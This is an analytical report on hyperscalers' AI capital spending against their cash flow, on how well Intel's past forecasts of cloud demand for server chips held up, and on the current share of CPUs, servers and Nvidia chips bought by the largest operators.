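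The four firms expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about 75% more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion in the third quarter. The table combines these figures with quarterly results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the firms' earnings. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment, and free cash flow is what remains after capital spending.

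| Firm | Operating cash flow, 2025 ($bn) | Capital spending, 2025 ($bn) | Capital spending expected, 2026 ($bn) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 139.5 | 134.7 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.5 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 160.5 | 118 | 170 | +18.6 |

In 2025 the four firms' capital spending equalled 72% of their operating cash flow, so they could have paid for all of it without borrowing. But higher spending does not buy proportionally more capacity. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* for the first quarter of 2026 reports that the firms' main complaint to investors had shifted from a lack of capacity to the soaring cost of components.

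### The forecast that cash would run short

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow at five firms, the four above plus Oracle. It fitted exponential curves to their quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow curve at a different date shifted that estimate to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters.

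The five firms' spending overtook their cash flow at about the time Epoch AI had projected. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the firms spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash, enough to cover at most 97.5% of the spending. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011, and a year earlier the firms had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

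Epoch AI's dates for individual firms were less accurate. On its trends, free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's in the third. One bad quarter can have other causes. Alphabet's latest included a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up stocks of TPUs to sell, but its free cash flow would still have been negative without the fine.

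The firms' position looks better over a full year. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $62 billion for the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. That total excludes Oracle and includes the last quarter of 2025, when spending was lower and Amazon collected cash from holiday sales. Amazon had negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over the same period, according to Amazon (2026). Its operating cash flow of $168.3 billion covered about 80% of its investment.

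### Shareholders, lenders and landlords

Shareholders have already borne some of the cost. Ehsan found that the five firms spent $81.8 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. They still paid $37 billion in dividends. Adding these dividends and the 2026 buybacks to the $14 billion shortfall leaves the firms about $65 billion to find from savings, borrowing or new shares.

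Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter. The Decoder had reported an $85 billion share sale earlier in the year. On 29 October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017, although its cash flow still covered its capital spending. These firms are not about to run out of money. Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

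Some spending never appears as capex. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors own the rest, and Meta will start paying rent when the sites are ready, in 2028 and 2029. For the Louisiana site, Hyperion, Meta has guaranteed the investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease, so it keeps much of the risk of having built too much. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that have not started. Together, these commitments equal more than five years of its capex at the 2026 rate.

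Customers' contracts support these promises. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* reports that in September Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and AWS had $578 billion. At its current rate of sales, AWS would take about three years to earn that amount. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) describes a "frenzy of deals" with AI developers, whose ability to pay depends partly on raising more money. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing.

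Some chip suppliers invest in their own customers, and some of that money returns to them as revenue. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also rents it Trainium chips. Nvidia has invested in customers including OpenAI and CoreWeave. Such deals let an AI developer grow faster than its own sales would allow, but they also make demand weaker evidence that the chips are worth their price. If the developer fails, its supplier loses both a customer and an investment.

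### Race or overbuild?

Operators argue that computing capacity is scarce and that a firm without it will lose customers to one that has it. In the third quarter of 2026 sales grew by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, after depreciation. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy has an interest in describing demand as strong. Microsoft's results are better evidence of a shortage, because it spent less than planned only when outside suppliers delivered data centres late.

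Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that future sales will justify the investment. In *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, Murugaboopathy and Dogra used analysts' forecasts from July 2026 to compare 2027 with 2025. On those forecasts, the five firms' annual capital spending would rise by $534 billion and their operating cash flow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra investment for each extra dollar of cash flow. S&P's credit analysts, whom 王 cites, expect cash flow after investment at six large operators to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029. In *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*, Buckley reports that the research firm Dell'Oro has also warned of possible overcapacity.

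The annual cost of the equipment depends on how long the chips stay useful. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, about 65% of it on servers and network equipment that it expects to last six years. Spread over six years, that $33 billion comes to $5.6 billion a year. If better chips made the equipment obsolete after three years, the annual cost would be $11 billion, and the profits reported now would turn out to have been overstated.

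Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. Meta's shares fell 7% on 22 October and Alphabet's fell more than 12% a week later, partly because of weak advertising sales. Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, as D'Innocenzio reported, even though its cloud sales were growing faster than at any time in nearly five years. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, just as the firms have begun to need outside money, but they don't show that any data centre is idle.

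Evidence from late 2026 points to a current shortage of computing, but there could still be a glut in 2028 or 2029, when much of what firms are now ordering will be running. Firms may also build too much in total even if each is right to fear falling behind. Microsoft's decisions show how hard this is to judge. In late 2024 it slowed construction and gave up gigawatts of leases, then told investors a quarter later that its spending would not slow after all.

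## What share of server chips did Intel expect mega data centres to buy, and was it right?

Between 2006 and 2010, Intel executives publicly made three forecasts of demand from large data centres. The first, that very large sites would take a quarter of all servers by 2010, was far too high. The later two, that cloud or mega data centres would take 20–25% of Intel's server chips by about 2012, were roughly right, though perhaps a year or two early. None of the three extended far enough to show how large the share would become. By 2018, public cloud firms accounted for 43% of the revenue of Intel's data-centre business.

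### Three forecasts of different things

| Date and speaker | Share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006, Justin Rattner | Mega data centres: about 5% of all servers delivered | Sites with over 100,000 servers: 25% of all servers sold by 2010 |
| February 2009, Jason Waxman | Any kind of cloud: up to 14% of server purchases | Cloud data centres: 20–25% of Intel's server chips by 2012 |
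| January 2010, Jason Waxman | Mega data centres: about 10% of Intel's server chips | At least double within three years |

The 2006 figure of 25% comes from Rattner's speech on mega data centres. In Intel's transcript, *Justin Rattner Keynote* (2006), he attributes it to unnamed others ("some estimate") and calls it possible. iTnews' *Intel pushes for 80-core CPU by 2010* made the claim firmer and changed its meaning, reporting that Intel predicted "terra-scale servers" would make up about 25% of server sales. Tera-scale was Intel's label for its research into chips that could do a trillion calculations a second, so the report described a type of server rather than the size of the site, which Rattner had been talking about.

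Rattner also said the trend came from a large online service, which he did not name, that had shown Intel its plan to run nine times as many servers within five years. This meant multiplying the number of servers by 9^(1/5), or about 1.55, each year, which is 55% annual growth. Rattner then extended the trend to all online services. For their share of the market to rise from 5% to 25% in four years, it would have to multiply by 5^(1/4), or about 1.5, each year. Increasing their purchases by 55% a year would achieve this if the whole market grew by about 4% a year. The estimate was therefore plausible only if the other services grew about as fast as this one.

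Waxman, who ran high-density computing in Intel's server group, said that "as much as 14 percent" of server purchases were going into some sort of cloud (eWeek, *Intel Sees Its Processors as the Foundation of Cloud Computing*, 2009). Eleven months later he gave a figure of 10% (HPCwire, *Intel Sees Future in Mega Data Center*, 2010).

The two figures don't conflict, because "cloud" covers more than "mega data centre". A company can run a private cloud in a data centre of any size, and eWeek includes the private clouds of Fortune 500 firms in the demand. The 14% was also an upper limit on the share of all server purchases, whereas the 10% was a share of Intel's chips. If both figures were right and the servers had similar numbers of chips, up to four of the 14 percentage points, or about 29% of cloud purchases, went to sites too small for Intel to call mega data centres.

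### How fast the large buyers had to grow

To double its share of the market in three years, a group of buyers must multiply that share by 2^(1/3) = 1.26 each year. If the market grows by 5% a year, the group's purchases must grow by 32%, since 1.26 × 1.05 = 1.32. Waxman's 2009 forecast implied slower growth in share, by a factor of 1.13 a year to go from 14% to 20% in three years, or 1.21 to reach 25%.

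Mega data centres' share had already risen from about 5% in September 2006 to about 10% in January 2010, or 23% a year. That was less than half the rate the 2006 estimate required, but close to the 26% in Waxman's forecast, so he was more or less extending the recent trend. The comparison is rough because the 5% was a share of all servers and the 10% was a share of Intel's chips.

Waxman's figure implies that the 2006 estimate was too high by a factor of 2.5, but another figure is closer to the estimate. Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research division, said in 2009 that a handful of internet companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, were buying 20% of all servers, according to InformationWeek's *Microsoft*. Rough Type's *The coming of the megacomputer*, a post by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, puts that at more than 1.5 million servers a year out of about 8 million.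 Carr added that it was unclear how Google fitted in, since it assembled its own servers.

Rashid's figure is hard to reconcile with Waxman's. A few firms can't buy 20% of all servers if all clouds together buy at most 14%, unless Intel didn't count services such as web search as "cloud". Intel probably knew better, because it sold chips to many of these firms, while Microsoft could be sure only of its own purchases. Even if Rashid was right, the 2006 estimate was too high, because his 20% included servers in sites of any size.

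### From three server makers to eight

Because Google built its own servers, large buyers were hard to see in ordinary market statistics. Dice's *Google* (2012) reported figures that Diane Bryant, who ran Intel's data-centre group, gave *Wired* in September 2012. In 2008, HP, Dell and IBM accounted for 75% of Intel's server chip revenue. By 2012, it took eight server makers to reach 75%. One of them was Google, which did not sell servers and which Bryant ranked "something like number five on that list".

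Bryant did not give Google's share, but it can't have been more than 15%, because the four makers above Google each bought at least as much as it did and the five together had no more than 75%. Google had been buying chips directly from Intel for at least five years by then, according to RPX's *Google is Intel’s Largest Direct Cloud Customer* (2012).

The analyst Rob Enderle disputed the idea in Datamation's *Death of the Big Three Server Market Is Premature*. According to the research firm IDC, the three makers' sales volume slipped by only 2% between 2008 and 2010, within IDC's margin of error, and their revenue did not fall. Enderle thought Google and Facebook were repeating an old mistake by building their own hardware and would go back to buying servers once someone noticed the waste.

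IDC's numbers for 2012 seem to support him. HP had 29.6% of server revenue, IBM 29.2% and Dell 16.0%, which adds up to 74.8%, almost exactly the share of Intel's chips that Bryant said the three had taken four years earlier. But IDC and Bryant were measuring different things:

- IDC counted finished servers that one company sold to another. Google's home-made servers never went on sale, so they were missing from both Google's share and the total. Enderle accepted that research firms did not count them.
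- IDC's revenue figures included expensive machines without Intel chips, such as IBM's mainframes. As late as 2015, servers with other kinds of processor were about 1% of shipments but 20% of revenue, according to IDC data in The Next Platform, a trade publication.

Enderle's comparison also stopped in 2010, two years before Bryant's. Both sides could be right about the big three's sales because, as Route Fifty (2012) noted, Bryant gave percentages, not volumes. HP, Dell and IBM could have bought as many chips as ever while other buyers bought more.

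Bryant's figures are an imperfect test of Intel's forecasts because they show who built the servers, not where the servers went. Some of the new names were ordinary manufacturers. According to the slides in Bryant (2012), in *Investor Meeting 2012*, Chinese server makers tripled their volume between 2008 and 2011. Conversely, Dell's custom-design division sold servers to very large data centres, and those would have counted as Dell's. The move from three makers to eight is good evidence that direct purchase had become important, but it can't show whether mega data centres were buying 15% or 25% of Intel's chips.

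### The Super 7

By 2015 Intel called its largest cloud customers the "Super 7": Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in the United States, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China. *Secrets of Intel's "Super 7" Cloud Computing Customers* (Higginbotham, 2015) reports that most of them designed their own servers and that contract manufacturers such as Quanta built many of the machines. Enderle's prediction that the internet firms would return to standard servers had failed.

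These customers got new chips about six months before anyone else. They also replaced servers every three years, while most companies waited four or five. A firm that replaces 300,000 servers every three years buys 100,000 a year, while one that replaces the same number every five years buys 60,000. The first firm's share of chip sales is two-thirds larger, although both have the same number of servers. So in the 2010s, the large operators' share of new chips was probably larger than their share of servers in use, even before counting their faster growth.

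Large buyers also began to influence chip design. Facebook says it worked with Intel for three years on the Broadwell-D processor. Each of Facebook's new servers would hold only one processor, so its engineers had Intel remove the links between processors, which made the chip cheaper to produce. By 2018 custom designs made up over 55% of the CPUs Intel sold to cloud providers, according to Shenoy (2019) in *2019 Intel Investor Meeting*.

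Bryant expected the group to widen. She told Higginbotham that about 50 companies, including Uber and Airbnb, were starting to buy in the same way, and that firms typically began to tailor their hardware once they bought more than 10,000 servers a year. Intel called these smaller cloud firms the "next wave". According to Shenoy's slides, Intel's sales to them grew by 33% in 2018, but its sales to all cloud providers grew by 40%, so sales to the Super 7 must have grown by more than 40%.

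### The share in Intel's own accounts

Intel never published the percentage of its server chips that went to mega data centres in 2012 or 2013, so its forecast can't be checked directly. The closest figure is public cloud providers' share of its Data Center Group's revenue, which Skillern (2018), in *Data-Centric Innovation Summit*, gives for 2014 and the first half of 2018.

| Period | Public cloud share of Data Center Group revenue | Basis |
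|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23% | Intel |
| 2017 | About 37% | Calculated |
| First half of 2018 | 43% | Intel |
| 2019 | About 48% | Calculated |

The calculated rows use 43% as the share for the whole of 2018 and apply the growth rates in Intel's annual report for 2019. Sales to cloud providers grew by 40% in 2018 and 13% in 2019, while the group's total revenue grew by 21% and 2%. The 2014 figure has some outside support, because The Next Platform estimated that year's cloud revenue at $3.2 billion out of $14.4 billion, or 22%.

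Some people quote higher figures because they include telecoms providers. Shenoy's chart shows cloud and telecoms providers' combined share of revenue rising from about 40% in 2014 to about 65% in 2018. In early 2019, The Next Platform described them as having swapped places with enterprises and governments, whose share had fallen to a third.

The 2014 figures allow a rough estimate of the public cloud share in 2012, the year of Waxman's first target. In 2014, a 23% share of the group's $14.4 billion revenue was $3.3 billion. If cloud sales had grown by 25% a year since 2012, the minimum rate that Bryant's slides forecast at the time, they would have been $2.1 billion in 2012. The group's revenue was about $10 billion in 2010, so steady growth would put it at about $12 billion in 2012. The public cloud share that year would then be about 18%, or 16% if cloud sales had grown by 30% a year.

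The 2009 forecast of 20–25% included private clouds, which would add something to the 18%, so the forecast was probably about right or slightly too high. The 2010 forecast of at least 20% by early 2013 covered only mega data centres. By the same calculation, public cloud as a whole reached 20% in about 2013, but some of it ran in smaller sites, so mega data centres probably reached 20% a year or two later than Waxman forecast.

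Neither verdict is firm, because share of revenue can differ from share of chips. Large customers can negotiate discounts, which would make their share of chips larger than their share of revenue. But they also paid extra for custom designs, which would have the opposite effect. The group's revenue also included network and storage products.

The 43% for 2018 also included a temporary boost. Early that year, researchers disclosed two security flaws in processors, Meltdown and Spectre, and the software fixes slowed down existing servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel data center CPU sales hit the lowest point in 13 years*, cloud providers bought more Intel chips to make up for the lost performance. Intel's sales to cloud providers then fell in the first half of 2019, as they used up the chips they had bought. The cloud share still rose over the full year, partly because sales to enterprises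 and governments fell by 14%. Had those sales stayed level, the cloud share would have been about 45% in 2019, so nearly half of the increase came from that decline.

### Did Intel have a reason to exaggerate?

Intel wanted to sell chips for cloud data centres. Days before HPCwire carried the 10% figure, Pimentel (2010), in *Intel aims for the cloud as businesses ramp IT spending*, quoted the company as saying it was in "an excellent position to benefit" from their construction. In 2006, Rattner was speaking to developers whom Intel hoped to recruit to the work. A supplier in that position gains from making a trend sound inevitable, because investors then pay more for its shares and partners design products around its chips.

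If that interest had coloured everything, Intel should have overestimated the cloud share throughout. Its later forecasts went wrong in a more interesting way. They were too high for total revenue every time:

| Forecast | Data Center Group revenue expected | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, Kirk Skaugen | $20bn in 2015 | $16.0bn |
| 2012, Diane Bryant | $20bn in 2016 | $17.2bn |
| 2014, Diane Bryant | About $25bn in 2018 (15% growth a year) | $23.0bn |

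Skaugen, Bryant's predecessor, gave the first of these in eWeek's *Intel Sees Insatiable Need for Data Center Processors Through 2015*. Intel seems to have underestimated cloud revenue, though. In 2015 it showed analysts a chart of expected revenue for 2018 without numbers on the axes. The Next Platform measured the bars and estimated that cloud revenue would grow by around 75%, from $3.2 billion to about $5.6 billion, or 22% of the total, the same share as in 2014. Actual cloud revenue was nearly $10 billion, 43% of the $23 billion total. The Next Platform also estimated from the chart that enterprise revenue would be just under $10 billion, but it was about $8 billion, even though Intel's later category also included governments.

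So Intel was optimistic about total sales, and above all about sales to its traditional customers, which makes commercial sense. It had little reason to want a few powerful buyers to take a larger share, because they could press for lower prices. But it had good reason to argue that cloud computing would not reduce the number of chips the world needed. There was a real risk of such a reduction, because pooling many companies' demand lets fewer servers do the same work. In slides for the 2014 investor meeting, Bryant responded to this risk with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total once it becomes more efficient to use.

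The argument is partly right, as the group's revenue did grow by 12% a year from 2014 to 2018. But The Next Platform blames the shift to cloud architectures for the slowdown in enterprise spending that forced Intel to cut its 2011 forecast. Each company that moved its work from its own servers to Amazon's raised the cloud share in two ways, by adding to Amazon's purchases and by cutting its own.

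Bryant said that enterprises had bought in regular seasonal patterns for twenty years, while the cloud market was "much harder to predict", even for the cloud firms. About seven customers provided most of the growth, so a change of plan at one of them could upset Intel's numbers for a quarter.

### The chips that Intel did not expect

In all three early forecasts, "server chip" meant a CPU, and two of them counted only Intel's. Counting only Intel's made little difference for the next few years. Intel had over 95% of server shipments in 2015, so a share of its chips was nearly the same as a share of all server CPUs.

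Intel foresaw some of what these data centres would be used for. At the 2006 forum its chief executive, Paul Otellini, talked about real-time speech translation and video search, both of which now depend on AI. He expected them to run on processors with many cores, and showed a prototype with 80. In 2012 Bryant's slides promoted another many-core Intel chip, for supercomputers, with a quotation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that "most of this software does not run on a GPU". That was a fair point about existing programs, but AI developers wrote new software for GPUs, and accelerators became the most expensive part of the largest data centres.

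Intel also faced unexpected competition from its own customers. Bryant's 2014 slides quote James Hamilton, by then at Amazon, on the cost of switching to Intel's competitors: "it's not quite there". Amazon later designed its own server CPU, Graviton, and Intel's annual report for 2019 lists cloud providers' in-house designs among its competition, along with Nvidia's GPUs and chips based on designs from the British firm Arm.

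Waxman's measure was a percentage of Intel's server chips, so it can fall when large operators switch to in-house chips, even if they use as many CPUs as before. Suppose that Intel sells 100 server CPUs, 50 of them to large operators, which then replace 20 of theirs with their own designs. Their share of Intel's sales falls from 50% to 37.5% (30 of 80), although they still use half of all the CPUs. Competition from AMD, the other main maker of processors that run the same software as Intel's, has weakened the measure further. AMD had over 27% of shipments and 40% of revenue in their shared server market in the first half of 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Xeon 7*, and by early that year Intel's data-centre CPU sales had fallen to less than half of their 2020 peak. The measure would now leave out much of what the largest operators buy.

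## What share of server chips do the largest operators buy now?

The largest operators buy about half, or slightly more, of each of the following: server CPUs sold, whole servers sold and Nvidia's AI chips. Their share of all new server chips is probably higher, because they also design chips for their own use, which most sales figures leave out.

| What the figure counts | Who counts as a large buyer | Period | Share |
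|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD server CPUs, by number | The four largest hyperscalers | 2025 estimate | About 50% |
| Servers of all kinds, by revenue | Anyone who buys direct from a contract manufacturer | April–June 2026 | 53.9% |
| Nvidia's data-centre products, by revenue | Public clouds and the largest consumer internet firms | Quarter to October 2026 | 56% |

These figures are so close partly by chance. Each covers a different group of buyers, and a server full of GPUs adds one or two to a count of CPUs but about $170,000 to a revenue total.

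### Half of the CPUs on sale

Intel and AMD make x86 processors, which most existing server software runs on. The two firms shipped 5.5 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2024, a rate of about 22 million a year, according to *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm*, a mid-2025 opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering. The article estimates that the four largest hyperscalers buy half of them, or roughly 11 million a year.

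The article gives no source for its claim that just four firms account for half of the x86 server market, so the figure is an informed guess. It does fit the earlier trend, as it would be a further rise from early 2018, when all public cloud firms together provided 43% of Intel's data-centre revenue.

A count of processors gives cheap and expensive ones equal weight. AMD's server CPUs sell for almost twice as much as Intel's, so a buyer that prefers AMD has a larger share of spending than of units. The count also doesn't measure how much more each processor can do than the one it replaces. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one new CPU can replace ten or more old ones. An operator that modernises quickly could therefore add capacity while buying fewer chips.

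### Chips that never go on sale

Amazon has a chip factory make its Graviton CPUs and puts them in its own servers. It rents customers time on the chips but doesn't sell them. Google does the same with Axion and Microsoft with Cobalt, and all three firms license designs from Arm. Because the finished processors aren't sold on the open market, they don't appear in Intel's or AMD's shipments, and any share calculated from those shipments leaves them out.

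If the large operators buy 50 of the 100 CPUs on sale and make 50 more for themselves, they get 100 of the 150 new CPUs. Their share of new CPUs is then 67%, although their share of sales is 50%.

The effect of counting in-house chips depends on how many there are, and estimates differ widely. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that hyperscalers might make a million Arm-based CPUs in 2025. Adding those to both the hyperscalers' chips and the total gives 12 million out of 23 million, which raises the share only from 50% to 52%.

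Arm's forecast implies a much larger effect. Awad, in *Half of the Compute Shipped to Top Hyperscalers in 2025*, predicted early that year that "close to 50 percent" of the compute shipped to top hyperscalers would be Arm-based. If that meant half of the processors they bought, hyperscalers that bought 11 million x86 chips would also have bought 11 million Arm chips. Their share of all new server CPUs would be 22 million out of 33 million, or 67%, the same as in the illustration.

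The forecast is hard to believe if it refers to the number of processors. It includes in-house chips and Grace, the Arm-based CPU that Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs. Awad notes that the four largest American cloud providers had ordered 3.6 million of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia pairs one Grace with two of these GPUs, so the orders would include at most 1.8 million Graces. Adding a million in-house chips gives 2.8 million Arm processors against 11 million x86 processors, which would put Arm's share at 20%. Semiconductor Engineering also rejected the forecast, but it wrongly compared Arm's 50%, a share of what top hyperscalers receive, with its own estimate of 15% for all data centres.

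Late in 2025 Arm's O'Driscoll checked the forecast against three quarters of shipments and wrote in *How Arm is redefining compute through the converged AI data center* that the market was "right on track". Neither Arm executive defined "compute", which could mean processors, processor cores or something else.

O'Driscoll's best evidence is that Graviton had provided over half of Amazon's new CPU capacity for three years running. But Semiconductor Engineering's rough figures for Amazon in 2024, half a million Gravitons and 2.5 million x86 chips, would make Graviton only 17% of the total. Amazon may buy far fewer x86 chips than the other three firms. Or its "capacity" may be a count of cores, of which the newest Graviton has 192, in which case Arm's claim could be true of cores but not of processors.

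Arm has a commercial interest in the forecast, since it earns money from these designs and undecided customers may choose what others seem to be choosing. But the forecast's critics seem to count too few in-house chips. The largest operators' share of all new server CPUs is therefore probably between just over half and two-thirds.

AI hardware is pushing that share up. According to Wong and Patel, Amazon pairs one Graviton CPU with every four of its newest Trainium accelerators. Half a million of those accelerators would use 125,000 Gravitons, and x86 makers would have had no chance to sell Amazon CPUs for the job.

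### Servers, and who builds them

IDC measures sales of whole servers rather than chips. Large operators often bypass the server brands and order directly from the contract manufacturers that build the machines, a category IDC calls ODM Direct. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that ODM Direct accounted for $89.7 billion, or 53.9%, of second-quarter server revenue, down from 60.6% a year earlier.

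ODM Direct sales still grew by 35%, but all other server sales grew by 78%. Dell's sales rose by 165% to $22.2 billion, and that increase made up about two-fifths of the growth outside ODM Direct. Even so, Dell had only 13.4% of the market. The five largest brands together had about 30%, whereas HP, IBM and Dell had three-quarters in 2012.

ODM Direct describes how a server reaches its buyer, though people often use it as a stand-in for hyperscalers. The category misses the branded servers that hyperscalers buy and includes neoclouds' orders from contract manufacturers. If one hyperscaler moved a $5 billion order from a contract manufacturer to Dell, the ODM Direct share would drop by three percentage points, although the firm would be buying the same amount of equipment. Such shifts could explain some of the fall from 60.6%, but IDC's published totals don't show how much.

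Prices complicate the comparison further. The average GPU server cost nearly $170,200, up 44% in a year, and the average server without accelerators cost almost $13,000, up 34%. If one firm bought 100 GPU servers and another bought 100 servers without accelerators, their shares by number would be equal, but the first would account for 93% of their combined spending. Across the market, revenue rose by 52% and the number of servers by 15%, so the average price rose by about 32%. Stolarski and colleagues attribute the price increases mainly to expensive memory and scarce components.

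IDC's figures cover processors and accelerators that counts of x86 chips leave out. Servers with processors other than x86 brought in 44.8% of revenue, and sales of servers with accelerators other than GPUs, a group that includes custom designs such as Google's, more than tripled to $27.5 billion. The 44.8% is weak evidence for Arm's forecast because it covers all buyers, and most of the price of a server with Nvidia's Grace CPU is for the GPUs next to it. The revenue may also understate in-house designs, since a manufacturer's bill may leave out chips that the operator supplies.

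### Nvidia's customers

Nvidia is the largest seller of accelerators, and its accounts contain the newest figures. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion (56%) of that as "Hyperscale".

The categories date only from May 2026. Nvidia (2026) defines Hyperscale as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Everyone else, including neoclouds, state programmes and ordinary companies, is in "ACIE" (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise).

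Three months after introducing the split, Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and revised its figures for earlier quarters to match. The table shows Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue before and after the move, calculated from Nvidia's original and revised quarterly figures.

| Quarter to | May 2026 version | Revised version |
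|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | – | 55% |
| October 2026 | – | 56% |

Epoch AI, which has collected Nvidia's statements about its customers since 2024, records a third figure for the quarter to January 2026. Nvidia originally put hyperscalers at "slightly over 50%" and explained that it meant its five largest hyperscaler customers. In some earlier quarters, it put "large cloud service providers" at about 50%, a category that Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. Combining these figures into one series would produce trends that only reflect changes in definition.

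### The customer that moved

Nvidia has not named the company. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Benzinga (2026), believes it is SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites. He estimates that SpaceX provided about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July and 3% in the quarter before. The Next Web (2026) reports that SpaceX has turned Colossus into a rental business, a change of business model that would fit Munster's view.

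Subtracting the old Hyperscale figures from the revised ones shows that the company bought $8.4 billion of equipment in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the next. The second amount is 6.3% of Nvidia's revenue and about twice Munster's estimate for that quarter, so the estimate was probably too low. Munster is probably right that the company is SpaceX, though, because the timing of the spending fits. The company spent $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2024, just before the first Colossus opened, and only $0.3 billion in the same quarter a year later.

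A single customer could therefore shift the Hyperscale share by up to 13 percentage points, more than most of the changes that commentators try to explain.

Rental causes a related problem, because the buyer of a chip is not always its user. Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent these chips from October 2026 to June 2029. Leong's (2026) *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* also mentions Google as a hosting customer. Nvidia records the sale under SpaceX, and its accounts do not show that Google will use the chips. Before the reclassification, they would have counted as demand from outside the hyperscalers. Any neocloud that rents chips to a hyperscaler has the same effect on the figures.

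### Five buyers and their own accelerators

Nvidia doesn't publish how much each hyperscaler buys. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. Epoch AI started from financial analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements and each firm's capital spending. The method works better for Microsoft and Meta than for Amazon and Google, whose spending also covers their own chips.

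The five estimates add up to nearly 60%. The whole Hyperscale category was 55% in Nvidia's May figures for the year to January 2026, so one or two of the estimates are probably a little high. But Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer, which would make their share of chips slightly larger than their share of revenue.

Nvidia's revenue also leaves out accelerators that operators design themselves. Epoch AI puts Google's spending on TPU chips in 2025 at $12–13 billion. Adding $12.5 billion to both the hyperscalers' purchases and the total raises their share from 55% to 57%. This understates the effect, because it counts TPUs at the price Google pays and Nvidia chips at Nvidia's selling price, which includes a gross margin of about 75%. Including Amazon's Trainium chips would raise the share further.

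The distinction between in-house and market chips is also becoming less clear, because Google is starting to sell its TPUs to other firms. Epoch AI therefore plans to stop attributing all TPUs to Google.

### Why CPUs are scarce again

For several years, little AI spending went to CPUs. Wong and Patel report that Intel shipped over 100 million of its main server CPUs in the five years to November 2022, or about 20 million a year. In late 2024, Intel and AMD together were shipping at only a slightly higher rate.

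Two uses of AI have since revived demand. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. If the task is to write a program, accelerators run the model, but CPUs must compile and run the program and check the result before the model can learn from it. Thousands of these tests run at once, and slow ones leave the accelerators idle.

The other is AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. An agent planning a trip may search dozens of websites, query databases and run small programs between reasoning steps. All of that is CPU work, and one agent can generate far more of it than a person browsing the web.

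At one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites, a 48 MW building for CPUs and storage supports 295 MW of GPUs, a ratio of about one to six. Wong and Patel expect that the ratio may have to rise, because accelerators are gaining performance per watt faster than CPUs. If GPUs did twice as much work per watt and CPUs did not improve, the same GPU building would need 96 MW of CPUs and storage.

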